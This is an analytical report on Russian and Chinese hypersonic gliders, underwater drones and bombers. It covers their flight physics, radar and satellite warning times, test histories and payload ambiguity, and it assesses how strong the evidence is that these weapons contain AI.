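# AI and nuclear delivery systems in China and Russia: hypersonic gliders, underwater drones and bombers

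## What the weapons are and what AI in them means

China and Russia are developing new delivery platforms for warheads that are, or might be, nuclear. A delivery platform is the missile, vehicle, submarine or aircraft that takes a warhead to its target or to a launch point. The new platforms are gliders that cross the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, large underwater drones, new bombers, and unmanned combat aircraft, which carry weapons but no crew. Analysts report that both countries are building artificial intelligence (AI) into some of them. A platform's payload is whatever it carries, which may be a nuclear warhead, a conventional one, sensors, or nothing. A nuclear-capable platform could technically carry a nuclear weapon, whether or not anyone has assigned it one. A dual-capable platform can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Payload ambiguity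 is an observer's inability to tell which of the two is on board.

Both countries already have ballistic missiles that can reach the United States. They want other delivery systems in large part to preserve second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If a state fears that American missile defences could stop the few missiles it had left after a first strike, it has a motive to look for a way round those defences. President Putin said in March 2018 that Russia had pursued gliders in response to the United States withdrawing in 2002 from the treaty that limited missile defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing on gliders for the US Congress.

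Whether such weapons make nuclear war more likely depends on how they affect two kinds of stability. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability means that neither side gains by building more or new weapons. The Congressional Research Service describes how a fast weapon could undermine crisis stability and lead to a war that neither side had planned, if each believes it must hit the other's defended targets quickly or not at all. Launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before it arrives, makes this worse because leaders have only the incoming weapons' flight time to find out whether the alarm is real.

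### How each weapon reaches its target

The ballistic missile is the baseline for comparing the other weapons. Its rocket burns for a few minutes, then the warhead coasts through space under gravity alone and falls on its target. Anyone who tracks the warhead after the burn can work out roughly where it will land.

A hypersonic glide vehicle, or glider, launches on the same kind of rocket as a ballistic missile. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, divide its flight into boost, ballistic coast, re-entry, pull-up, glide and final dive. The boost and coast are much like those of a ballistic missile, but at re-entry the glider pulls out of its fall into near-level flight. Lift then carries it most of the remaining distance without an engine. To turn, it rolls to one side, so that part of the lift pushes it sideways.

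Speed is not what sets it apart. A glider needs minutes where an aircraft or a subsonic cruise missile needs hours, but the Congressional Research Service points out that it travels no faster than a ballistic warhead. Over intercontinental distances it is slower than a comparable ballistic missile on a flattened trajectory, as Tracy and Wright found when they simulated a craft based on the HTV-2, an experimental American glider. The cause is drag. For level flight, lift plus the apparent outward force of flying round a curved Earth has to equal gravity:

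(L/D) × ρv²/2β + v²/r = g

Here L/D is the ratio of lift to drag (2.6 for the simulated craft), ρ the density of the air, v the speed, β a measure of how little drag the craft has for its mass, r its distance from the Earth's centre and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 6 kilometres per second, a typical speed for the start of an intercontinental glide, the curvature term offsets more than half the weight. The simulated glider slows to 3 kilometres per second over 6,000 kilometres. At that speed the curvature term offsets only about a seventh of the weight, so the craft needs twice the lift at half the speed and must sink into air about eight times as dense to get it. Turning makes this worse, because lift directed sideways doesn't hold the craft up.

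In return, the attacker gets unpredictability, because the defender sees the launch but cannot tell from it where the glider will end up. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, hypersonic missiles also fly below the altitude at which midcourse defences, which intercept warheads in space, typically operate. But Tracy and Wright calculate that existing infrared satellites could see a glider for most of its flight, because friction with the air heats its skin to thousands of degrees. A glider's advantage therefore lies mainly in steering, which uses up speed and range that it cannot regain. That is a good reason to expect engineers to care about its control software.

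An underwater drone, or unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV), travels without a crew and mostly without radio contact, because seawater absorbs radio waves. It may be a very long-range torpedo with a warhead inside, or it may release a payload and return to port. At 56 knots, the reported speed of Russia's Poseidon, it would take about four days to travel 10,000 kilometres, compared with roughly half an hour for a ballistic missile. But it never enters the air or space that missile defences monitor. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that long-range vehicles in deep water must be autonomous because nobody can operate them remotely.

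A bomber either drops bombs over the target or launches missiles at it, sometimes from thousands of kilometres away. Evidence of AI in the aircraft is not evidence of AI in its missiles. A bomber takes hours to arrive and can turn back, so sending one on patrol does not commit a country to a strike the way firing an intercontinental missile does. Boulanin and colleagues think unmanned aircraft and underwater drones could also give leaders more time to decide and the option of recall. This seems right for aircraft but less certain for a drone deep underwater, because a recall order may not reach it.

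### Automation, autonomy and machine learning

AI is a catch-all term whose meaning shifts because, as Boulanin and colleagues remark, people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it is widely used. Three narrower terms are more useful. Automation is a machine carrying out fixed rules that someone wrote in advance, as a classical autopilot does. Autonomy is a machine choosing among actions in response to its surroundings without human input. Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer finds statistical patterns in data, instead of a programmer writing the rules. A neural network is a program made this way, and its behaviour comes from examples or from trial and error.

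A cruise missile that follows stored terrain maps, a design from the Cold War, shows how the three differ. One instrument measures the missile's height above the ground and another its height above sea level. The computer subtracts the first from the second to get the elevation of the ground. After a few kilometres, it compares the series of elevations with a map loaded before launch and finds the missile's position from the strip that matches best. It then corrects the error that has built up in the motion sensors, and the autopilot steers the missile back to its planned route.

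This is automation, because the missile reacts to its surroundings but cannot choose a route or target other than the one it was given. If engineers add a planner that, on detecting an enemy radar, compares several ways around it and takes the safest, the missile becomes autonomous, even though it still contains no machine learning. If they instead leave the route fixed and replace the height-matching rule with a neural network trained on pictures of the ground, they have added machine learning without making the missile more autonomous. A press report could call any of these missiles "AI-guided" without saying anything false.

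Experts disagree on where automation ends and autonomy begins. The US Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, reserves "autonomous" for systems that can compose and select their own courses of action. The historian of technology David Mindell sees only a difference of degree. Boulanin and colleagues side more with Mindell and treat autonomy as a complex form of automation. This broad definition lets them say that every ballistic missile already operates autonomously after launch. They also write that China's DF-ZF glider "will in practice fly autonomously", which is true of any hypersonic glider, with or without a neural network, since none has a pilot.

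The difference affects safety. When the map-matching rule fails, an engineer can trace the failure. A neural network's designers can see its inputs and outputs, but they struggle to explain why it produced a given output or to predict how it will behave on inputs unlike its training data. Boulanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes too small for a person to notice made an image-recognition program mislabel images.

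### Where AI could sit, and the decision to launch

"AI in a delivery system" can mean software in at least six places. Several of the examples below come from Lora Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), a SIPRI survey that covers the weapons function by function.

| Place | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Predicts how shapes, materials and engines will perform | The head of an Indian missile laboratory said in 2025 that it uses AI to streamline production (Saalman) |
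| Mission planning | Works out routes, refuelling and targeting before departure | American and Soviet planners sought automated help with this from the 1960s (Boulanin and colleagues) |
| Navigation | Establishes where the vehicle is | Matching ground heights to a stored map |
| Guidance and control | Sets the path to the target and moves the control surfaces to follow it | Several countries are exploring machine learning for controlling hypersonic vehicles (Boulanin and colleagues) |
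| Target recognition | Picks out the target in what the sensors detect | Pattern recognition would help China's DF-26 missile hit moving ships (Saalman) |
| Crew aids | Merges sensor data and suggests actions to the crew | China's H-6N and H-20 bombers "may have" some (Saalman) |

Design and mission planning happen on the ground. A glider whose shape was generated by a neural network may carry only an ordinary autopilot, so an accurate report that a weapons programme uses AI does not show that the weapon itself does.

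The decision to launch is separate from all six and belongs to command and control, the people, sensors and communications through which a government orders the use of nuclear weapons. The Soviet system Perimetr, in service from 1985, illustrates the separation. According to Boulanin and colleagues, if the system was switched on, a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and the link to the General Staff was dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. Perimetr used fixed rules rather than machine learning, yet it came far closer to the launch decision than a neural network that adjusts a glider's flaps.

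Most specialists want machine learning kept out of nuclear command and control, though Boulanin and colleagues note that two American experts called in 2019 for a fully automated system based on it. Human control, which governments define in various ways, is the principle that people, not machines, decide whether to use a weapon. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this principle for the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is compatible with a neural network steering a missile after a human has ordered the launch. Launching a missile amounts to using it, so the human who orders the launch has already made that decision. An unmanned aircraft or underwater drone could in principle set out carrying a nuclear weapon without an order to use it, and the decision would then still have to be made, perhaps when the vehicle is out of contact.

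### Saalman's contrast between Russia and China

Saalman (2020) wrote that Russia had made strides in developing AI-enabled platforms "and gearing them toward nuclear delivery", including a missile-carrying bomber with AI on board, hypersonic gliders and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. China was working to integrate neural networks that could make its gliders and its unmanned underwater and aerial vehicles more manoeuvrable. Observers took these to be platforms for conventional weapons, but they could come to carry nuclear ones. Russia had been much more explicit about the payload than China, which had "hedged".

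The article appeared on 14 April 2020 in the *East-West Wire*, the commentary service of the East-West Center in Honolulu. It is easily misattributed to the similarly named EastWest Institute, where Saalman was a senior fellow, because the institute posted the opening paragraphs six days later, with a link to the original, as *The Impact of AI on Nuclear Deterrence* (2020). The article is based on a talk Saalman gave at the Center (on 9 January, according to the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at Pacific Forum and East-West Center* (2020)) and on a SIPRI volume of October 2019, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. The volume already contained the payload half of the contrast. In a passage that does not mention bombers, Saalman (2019) described East Asian states as increasingly hedging on payloads, with the DF-ZF as China's example, and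 Russia as "more explicit" about its planned hypersonic vehicles and Poseidon.

The contrast makes two separate claims, that the platforms contain AI and that the two governments differ in openness about payload. The second is fairly easy to check against what the governments have said. The first is harder to check because the 2020 article is a short commentary that gives no source for any individual weapon, does not name the bomber, and does not say where in the Russian platforms the AI sits. The article is also slightly inconsistent on payload, since it describes Russia's gliders as able to carry nuclear or conventional warheads, whereas the Congressional Research Service says that Russia's deployed glider, Avangard, has a nuclear one. Two months after the article, a SIPRI study that Saalman co-wrote already described China's DF-ZF as dual-capable.

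### Four kinds of evidence

Outsiders learn about these weapons from official statements, technical papers, observed hardware or tests, and analysts' inferences. Official statements show what a government wants others to believe, and they are good evidence of payload but weaker evidence of performance. Technical papers record what researchers have tried, often only in simulation, and a paper from a military university does not show that any missile uses its method. Hardware on parade or a tracked test flight is the best proof that a platform exists and flies. But a photograph does not show the software or, usually, the type of warhead, so such observations are among the weakest evidence about a weapon's AI. Analysts infer the rest, so their conclusions depend on the quality of this other evidence.

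One passage in Saalman's 2026 survey shows how easily different uses of AI are confused. Saalman argues that as gliders enter China's missile force, the chances of AI inside them for manoeuvring and evading interception rise "exponentially". The example is a press report that China's Air Force Early Warning Academy had worked on AI to predict the course of hypersonic gliders. Predicting a glider's course is a task for the defender, so the report, if right, is evidence of research into tracking other countries' gliders, not of the software in China's own. Saalman then calls the DF-27 missile a "prime candidate" for AI because it reportedly carries a glider, an inference that rests on the previous one. The executive summary, under a heading about AI in nuclear systems, states without hedging that China "has integrated" precision guidance and manoeuvrability in its gliders.

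## Avangard, Russia's nuclear hypersonic glider

Avangard is a glider that Russia launches on a converted Soviet missile, the SS-19, from silos at Dombarovsky in the southern Urals. Putin presented Russia's gliders as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but work on Avangard began earlier. The trade publication Army Recognition traces it to the Soviet era, when it was already meant to counter American missile defences. It was then called Albatros, according to *Strategic Rocket Forces*, a page on nuclear-forces analyst Pavel Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. The withdrawal may explain why Russia kept funding a project it had already started.

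### Tests and deployment

The glider first appeared in public in 2004, according to Podvig's *Attempted test launch, probably of Avangard, from Dombarovskiy* (2026). Russia moved the tests from Baykonur in Kazakhstan to Dombarovsky in 2013. Outsiders could follow them partly through local newspapers, because residents around Vikulovo in western Siberia, where a rocket stage comes down, received warnings to stay away in September 2013, February 2015, April 2016 and December 2018. According to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2019), Russia almost cancelled the programme at some point, and Podvig counted only three successful tests.

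Putin unveiled Avangard on 1 March 2018, in the speech that also presented the Poseidon underwater drone. According to the defence publisher Janes, Putin announced on 26 December 2018 that a glider had flown about 6,000 kilometres from Dombarovsky to the Kura test range in Kamchatka and hit a simulated target. Russia declared the testing complete. On 27 December 2019, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu told Putin that the first unit had entered combat duty, according to Fortune (2019).

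Russia deployed about two Avangard missiles a year. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2020), crews put an old SS-19 into the silo first and fitted the glider later, so footage of a missile being loaded did not mean that an Avangard was operational. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, an annual estimate from the Federation of American Scientists, that the first regiment, the 621st, completed its rearmament in December 2021. The second, the 368th, reportedly did so in December 2023, but construction there was continuing in March 2026, and they think it may not be fully operational. Each regiment has six silos, and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) considers the deployment of all twelve missiles probably complete, ahead of the original target of 2027.

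Twelve gliders are a small part of Russia's arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues put about 892 warheads on its land-based ballistic missiles.

Avangard has had no known test flight since it entered service. Russia apparently planned one for 3–5 September 2026. It issued notices closing the airspace over the usual drop area near Vikulovo and, at Dombarovsky, only over the silo it had used for Avangard tests. Podvig infers that Russia called off the launch. Russia would almost certainly have announced a success, and he would expect it to cancel the notices early after a failure, but it let them expire. He calls this last point "rather circumstantial".

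### Sarmat, the expected successor to the SS-19

The Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, the missile that carries Avangard, between 1979 and 1984, so the glider will need another rocket. Kristensen and colleagues expect the new Sarmat heavy missile to replace the SS-19 eventually, but they give no date. They think a small number of Sarmats could probably carry the glider, though Sarmat is meant first to replace another Soviet missile, the SS-18.

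Sarmat also has a poor test record. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) lists a success in April 2022, an apparent failure in February 2023, a possible failure that October, an attempt in September 2024 that destroyed the test silo at Plesetsk in northern Russia, and another failure in November 2025. The second successful test, on 12 May 2026, was probably launched from Dombarovsky. Liang (2026), in *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*, cites open-source analysts who used safety announcements to place the launch there, and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) reported no sign by November 2025 of repairs to the Plesetsk silo. A photograph caption in Kristensen and colleagues places the launch at Plesetsk, probably by mistake.

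After the May test, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces told Putin that the first Sarmat regiment would be on duty at Uzhur in Siberia by the end of 2026. Satellite photographs suggest this may be happening. Shoaib (2026), in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies analysed a June image of Uzhur that shows a loading vehicle with its platform raised and empty beside a silo, and a crane of a type Russia has used to install payloads. No missile is visible. Images from October show activity at the Dombarovsky test silo, which could mean Russia had made another test launch or was preparing one. None of this is evidence that a Sarmat has carried an Avangard.

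### A flight from silo to target

A test flight starts with the SS-19's two liquid-fuelled stages, the first of which probably falls near Vikulovo. Podvig tentatively suggests that the second releases the glider and comes down in the Khanty-Mansi region, roughly 1,300 to 1,400 kilometres from the silo.

The best public guide to the rest of the flight is Tracy and Wright's simulation of an American glider on an American rocket, so the figures are only approximate for Avangard. After a short coast through space, the glider falls back into the atmosphere and starts to pull up at 7.1 kilometres per second. About ten minutes after launch and 3,100 kilometres from the silo, it settles into its glide at an altitude of 49 kilometres, having slowed to 6.1 kilometres per second. It sinks slowly as it loses speed. Near the target it rolls upside down, so that lift pulls it towards the ground, and dives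 steeply through the dense lower air.

If Avangard flies like this, a test to Kura includes only about 2,900 kilometres of gliding. Tracy and Wright calculate a maximum glide of 7,630 kilometres from a similar starting point. The publicly known test distance is therefore weak evidence of how Avangard's heat shield and controls would hold up on the longest flights.

### Minutes of warning

A radar on the ground cannot see past the horizon, and a low-flying object stays below the horizon for longer. If R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres) and h the object's altitude, the greatest distance at which the radar can see it, measured along the ground, is

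d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

A ground radar can see an object at an altitude of 40 kilometres from about 700 kilometres away, and one at 1,000 kilometres from about 3,400 kilometres away. The times in the table are based on a radar that stands at the target and can detect everything above its horizon. The simulated glider travels at about 4 kilometres per second at an altitude of 40 kilometres. A warhead falling from the top of an ordinary intercontinental arc covers the ground at an average of about 5 kilometres per second. For a warhead on a flattened trajectory, which is lower and faster, the table uses an altitude of 200 kilometres and a speed of 7 kilometres per second.

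| Incoming object | Altitude | Radar sees it from | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | 40 km | 700 km | 3 minutes |
| Warhead, flattened trajectory | 200 km | 1,600 km | 4 minutes |
| Warhead, ordinary trajectory | 1,000 km | 3,400 km | 11 minutes |

The glider therefore cuts about eight minutes from the eleven minutes of warning that a radar would give of an ordinary missile attack. But a ballistic missile on a flattened trajectory, a much older technology, cuts nearly as many. Radars placed well forward of the target would add warning time in every case, provided the glider did not fly around them.

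Infrared satellites restore most of the lost warning time because they detect the rocket's exhaust soon after launch. By Tracy and Wright's equations, a flight of 8,100 kilometres takes about 26 minutes, so a government with such satellites would have well over 20 minutes' warning that something was coming. Tracy and Wright also calculate that the older American satellites, a type first deployed in the 1970s, should detect a glider that starts at 6 kilometres per second for the first 19 minutes of its glide, or about three-quarters of its maximum range. The newer ones should detect it until it slows to 1.6 kilometres per second, after which it could swerve by at most 200 kilometres. The result for the newer satellites is less certain because it relies on a 2004 study of what such a satellite might achieve, not on the sensor's real specifications.

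Satellites cannot show where the glider is going while it still has the speed to turn, nor can they identify its warhead. A country without satellites can track the glider only by radar.

### Russian claims against independent models

Russia says that Avangard flies at 27 times the speed of sound, a figure repeated in OPB's *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile* (2026). Army Recognition gives Mach 28, or about 9.5 kilometres per second. That is too fast for ordinary gliding, because a craft flying horizontally at that speed would be moving faster than a satellite in low orbit (about 7.9 kilometres per second) and would have to direct its lift downward to stay in the atmosphere.

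Mach 27 is believable for a moment during re-entry, because the speed of sound is lower in cold air. In the very cold air at an altitude of 80 kilometres, Mach 27 is about 7.6 kilometres per second. The craft in Tracy and Wright's simulation has slowed to about Mach 18 by the start of its glide, and it keeps slowing. Mach 27 is therefore best read as a peak speed, not the speed at which Avangard would approach a target.

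The claim of intercontinental range is better supported. Avangard travels 3,100 kilometres before its glide begins, and adding the maximum glide distance gives a straight-line range of more than 10,000 kilometres.

These models are limited because they describe the American HTV-2 rather than Avangard. *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (Acton, 2015) derives the HTV-2's lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6 from US test data, and Avangard's may be higher. By the same equations, a glider with a ratio of 4 that started at 6 kilometres per second would still be travelling at about 4.5 after 6,000 kilometres, instead of 3. A follow-up study, *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023), covers the effect of better designs in an appendix. A higher ratio would make Avangard faster on arrival, but drag would still slow it and its heat would still be detectable.

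A glider can pass beneath defences that intercept warheads in space, but in Tracy and Wright's simulations it is slower than an ordinary ballistic warhead for most or all of the final dive, which makes it easier for any defences around the target to intercept. Wright and Tracy conclude that a glider apparently has to stay fast throughout the glide to evade defences. Every turn makes that harder. But the United States has built its defence against long-range missiles around interception in space, so Avangard does address the problem that worried Russian planners.

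### What steers it

Saalman's 2020 article lists hypersonic gliders among Russia's AI-enabled platforms, but there is little public evidence that Avangard uses AI. Putin described the glider as "manoeuvering horizontally and vertically" in the December 2018 test. If true, this shows that it has a working control system, but not what kind. Neither Podvig's account of the tests nor Kristensen and colleagues' survey of Russian missiles mentions onboard machine learning.

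A conventional autopilot could steer Avangard. It has to hold the craft at the right angle to the air, roll it to turn, and damp the slow rise and fall that a glider tends to develop around its natural altitude. Engineers can write rules for all of these tasks. The American space shuttle steered itself through re-entry from about Mach 25 by banking, using computers designed in the 1970s. Avangard's designers were flying prototypes by 2004, long before the current wave of neural networks, so a conventional autopilot seems more likely.

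This is only a guess, though, because Russia could have changed the software since. Tracking a flight would not settle the question, because a neural network and a set of written rules can fly the same path. A Russian technical paper or contract linking a learned controller to Avangard would be better evidence. Chinese researchers have published work on neural networks for hypersonic flight, but that is not evidence of what Russia has installed.

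### Which warhead

The same article describes Russian gliders as able to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Army Recognition says this of Avangard specifically, without giving a source. It may be technically possible, because a glider that can carry a nuclear warhead could probably carry a conventional one of similar size and weight, but it is almost certainly wrong as a description of the weapons at Dombarovsky.

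Avangard belongs to the Strategic Rocket Forces and is mounted on a missile that used to carry six nuclear warheads. Kristensen and colleagues include it in their estimate of Russia's nuclear-armed intercontinental missiles, and write that Russia keeps its silo-based missiles on alert with nuclear warheads. The warhead's yield remains unclear. One commenter on Podvig's website attributes a figure of two megatons to the Russian news agency TASS, which has puzzled readers there because it matches few known designs.

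Saalman's wording fits some of Russia's other fast missiles better. Kinzhal, which Russia has fired at Ukraine, and the intermediate-range Oreshnik are both dual-capable, according to Kristensen and colleagues, but both are ballistic missiles, not gliders. Russia also appears to be developing new gliders, including Gradient-RV and Anchar-RV. Their capabilities are still secret, so one could be dual-capable.

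## China's hypersonic gliders: DF-17, DF-27 and the 2021 orbital test

Russia's only type of glider in service is a nuclear weapon of intercontinental range. China started with a shorter-range weapon. Its best-known glider, the DF-ZF, is carried by the DF-17, a medium-range missile whose likely targets are bases and ships in the western Pacific. The longer-range DF-27 probably carries a glider too. In July 2021, according to American officials, China used a rocket to send a glider around the world. The system tested in 2021 is the most likely of the three to be nuclear, and outsiders know the least about it.

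### The DF-17 and its glider

American officials have reported test flights of the DF-ZF glider, which they first called the WU-14, since January 2014. China displayed it publicly in 2019 at the parade for the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic, pictured in RUSI's *China's New Hypersonic Capability*. The rocket that carries the glider is fairly ordinary. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) write in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, the yearly Nuclear Notebook estimate, that the DF-17 looks like an older missile, the DF-16, with a glider attached.

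The DF-17 entered service in 2020, according to a Pentagon report quoted in *China’s DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (Erickson, 2025). The Pentagon expected the DF-17 to replace some older short-range missiles.

Estimates of the DF-17's range differ. The Pentagon's yearly survey of China's armed forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), gives 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres, in a table row that covers both the DF-17 and the DF-21. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China develops missile to target planes thousands of kilometres away* (2026), gives 2,414 kilometres, a figure converted from a round 1,500 miles. By either estimate, the missile could reach Taiwan and much of Japan but not the American bases on Guam, roughly 3,000 kilometres from the Chinese mainland.

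The number of DF-17s China has is harder to estimate. Kristensen and colleagues leave the missile out because they count only nuclear forces. The Pentagon's estimate of at least 3,150 Chinese ballistic missiles in 2024, cited by The Straits Times, covers all types.

The same Bloomberg report cites one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter, who said that China had developed gliders that can launch air-to-air missiles, to threaten tankers, radar planes and flying command posts thousands of kilometres from the fighting. A single anonymous source is weak evidence that such a weapon works. If the claim is true, "conventional payload" covers more than an explosive warhead. The missile carrying the glider would take 20 minutes or more to reach its maximum range, and a large jet can fly about 300 kilometres in that time. The glider would therefore need updated information about the target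 during its flight, or the missiles it releases would have to find the aircraft themselves.

### The DF-27

Erickson traces several changes in the Pentagon's description of the DF-27. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon called it a "long-range" missile in development. Its 2022 report also cited official Chinese writings that give missiles of this class a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. In 2024 the Pentagon wrote that the DF-27 might carry a glider, and it also listed conventional and nuclear payloads. In 2025 it listed the missile as a conventional intercontinental ballistic missile already in service, for use against land targets and ships. According to Erickson, this makes China the first country publicly assessed to have fielded an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead.

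The DF-27's change of class from "long-range" to "intercontinental" may not reflect any change to its hardware. By the usual convention, an intercontinental missile flies more than 5,500 kilometres, and that threshold falls in the lower part of the DF-27's range band. The targets it can reach matter more than its class. At 8,000 kilometres, as Erickson points out, it could hit Alaska, Hawaii and part of the continental United States.

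Accounts of when it entered service are a mess. Kristensen and colleagues collect several:

- A Chinese military source told the *South China Morning Post* in 2023 that the DF-27 had been in service since 2019.
- A US intelligence assessment of February 2023 judged that China had probably fielded land-attack and anti-ship variants in limited numbers in 2022.
- The Pentagon's 2024 report said only that China may have deployed it.

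Kristensen and colleagues still describe China as "developing" the DF-27 and call the reporting on it "highly unclear". The Pentagon's 2025 listing is the firmest statement that the missile is in service, but the Pentagon published no evidence with it. In 2026 a video appeared that, according to its source, showed three DF-27 launchers driving through a city south of Beijing. The video is decent evidence that launchers exist, but it doesn't show what their missiles carry.

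It is also uncertain whether every DF-27 has a glider. A Chinese state broadcast in June 2021 showed a missile rumoured to be the DF-27, which looked like the shorter-range DF-26 with a conical glider on top. Better evidence for a glider comes from the same leaked US assessment of February 2023, which described a test in which a "multirole" glider for the DF-27 flew about 2,100 kilometres in 12 minutes.

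Those two figures give an average speed of about 2.9 kilometres per second. An ordinary ballistic missile would take about as long to cover the distance, which fits Tracy and Wright's finding that gliders are little or no faster. The flight covered well under half the DF-27's stated range. US analysts judged in the leaked document that the glider had a "high probability" of getting through American missile defences, according to EurAsian Times (2026), a regional news site. The test could not have demonstrated this, since nobody was trying to shoot the glider down.

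China may have kept the flight short so that the missile would land on its own territory. The Pentagon notes that since 1980 China has tested its intercontinental missiles inside its own borders, except for one launch into the Pacific in September 2024. A DF-27 fired to its full range of 8,000 kilometres would land outside China.

### The orbital test of 27 July 2021

On 16 October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that China had tested a nuclear-capable glider that travelled round the globe in low orbit, re-entered the atmosphere and flew towards its target. According to TWZ's *China Tested A Fractional Orbital Bombardment System*, a summary on a defence news site, five people confirmed the test to the newspaper. They said that a Long March 2C, a rocket China uses to launch satellites, had carried the glider into space in a launch that China did not disclose.

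The glider missed its target by "about two-dozen miles" (nearly 40 kilometres), according to *China Tests Orbital Hypersonic Weapon*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In November the *Financial Times* added that the glider had released something in flight. Bugos (2022), in *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile*, calls it an unspecified projectile, and TWZ's *China’s Hypersonic Mystery Weapon Released Its Own Payload And Nobody Knows Why* places the release over the South China Sea, while the glider was travelling at more than five times the speed of sound. The object could have been a decoy. Given the 2026 report about gliders that launch air-to-air missiles, China may already have been testing how to release a weapon at such speeds, but no public evidence connects that report to the 2021 test.

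China denied that it had tested a weapon. Its foreign ministry called the launch a "routine test of spacecraft to verify technology of spacecraft's reusability", as quoted by CSIS. The first newspaper report put the test in August, and TWZ's *China’s Claim That Its Fractional Orbital Bombardment System Was A Spaceplane Test* objected that the ministry was talking about a launch in July. That objection weakened within days, when the *Financial Times* reported two tests, on 27 July and 13 August. But Dongfang Hour, a publication on the Chinese space industry, points out that the spacecraft test China meant took place on 16 July. China had announced that flight at the time as a suborbital one that ended on an airfield in Inner Mongolia. The ministry's statement may well be true of the 16 July flight, but it does not explain the 27 July test.

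Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin declined to comment on the report, according to Bugos (2021), *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says*. General John Hyten, then the second-highest officer in the US military, later said that the missile had gone round the world and released a glider that came down close to its target in China. He thought that China might one day be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack on the United States. Lau (2023), in *How China projects Hypersonic Capabilities into Space*, recounts that an interviewer asked Hyten about Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Hyten replied that Sputnik had created a sense of urgency and that the July test "probably should" do the same. A Stanford FSI commentary took the opposite view in its title, *China's Hypersonic Weapons Tests Don't Have to be a Sputnick Moment*.

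The Pentagon formally confirmed the test in 2022, calling it the first "fractional orbital launch" of an intercontinental missile with a glider (quoted in TWZ's *More Details On China's Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*). This could still be consistent with the newspaper's report of a Long March 2C, because China developed that rocket from its DF-5 intercontinental missile. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon also said the flight covered about 40,000 kilometres and lasted at least about 100 minutes.

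These numbers are consistent with the story. Forty thousand kilometres is once around the Earth, which a satellite in a very low orbit covers in a little under 90 minutes. If the flight took longer, the vehicle must have flown part of the way more slowly, as a glider would in the atmosphere. But a returning spaceplane would also slow down, so the timing alone is not enough to determine whether the vehicle was a weapon or a spacecraft. The evidence for a weapon is American intelligence that outsiders cannot inspect and China's failure to give any account of the 27 July launch.

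### Radars that face north

A fractional orbital bombardment system puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circuit. The Soviet Union deployed such a weapon, without a glider, from 1969 until the early 1980s.

Orbital flight is attractive because it lets a vehicle cross the South Pole and reach the United States from the south. A ballistic missile is too slow to take that route. The shortest path from China to most of the United States runs over the Arctic, and the United States built its main missile-warning radars to watch the northern approaches and the oceans on either side. Its interceptors against long-range missiles are in Alaska and California for similar reasons. The Heritage Foundation's *China’s New Weapon Just Upped Global Threat Level*, a commentary from a conservative think tank, argues that physics, geography and the position of American radars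 would make such a vehicle hard to find and follow.

The orbit is also low. By the horizon calculation used for Avangard, a radar at the target could detect an object at an altitude of 150 kilometres for only about three minutes before it passed overhead. The glider makes the problem worse because its orbital track gives only a broad idea of the target, whereas a defender who saw the old Soviet weapon after it fired its braking rocket could work out where it would land.

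The southern route from China to Washington is about 29,000 kilometres, compared with 11,000 over the Arctic, and takes more than an hour, about twice as long. Infrared satellites would detect the rocket at launch, but it would look like one of China's frequent satellite launches. American officers might know of the launch an hour before impact but recognise it as an attack only a few minutes before. The United States also has some radar coverage to the south, from a large satellite-tracking radar in Florida that has faced that way since the 1960s.

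Hyten saw the weapon as a tool for surprise attack. A few gliders arriving from an unwatched direction could destroy command centres before anyone had decided how to respond, but they could not destroy the submarines and hundreds of silos with which the United States would retaliate. China may instead want to be sure that it can retaliate itself. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese-language sources that China's whole nuclear expansion stems from fear that its forces would not survive American strikes and missile defences. An orbital glider would help China retaliate because it avoids the interceptors. Kristensen and colleagues object that the American system is not meant to stop Chinese missiles, but that is American policy, and Chinese planners have little reason to rely on it.

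The retaliation reading seems to fit better, since China already had a small force and worried about defences. The other reading remains possible because the same hardware would serve either purpose.

### What the gliders carry

China made its clearest statement about any of these payloads at the 2019 parade. Xinhua, the state news agency, introduced the DF-17 as a conventional missile, while official commentary presented the DF-26 as both nuclear and conventional. China has been less clear about the DF-27. Its arms-control white paper of November 2025, which Zhang quotes, repeats that China will never use nuclear weapons first and keeps them at the minimum level its security requires, but those statements are about the whole force rather than any one missile.

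| System | China | Pentagon, 2025 | Kristensen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
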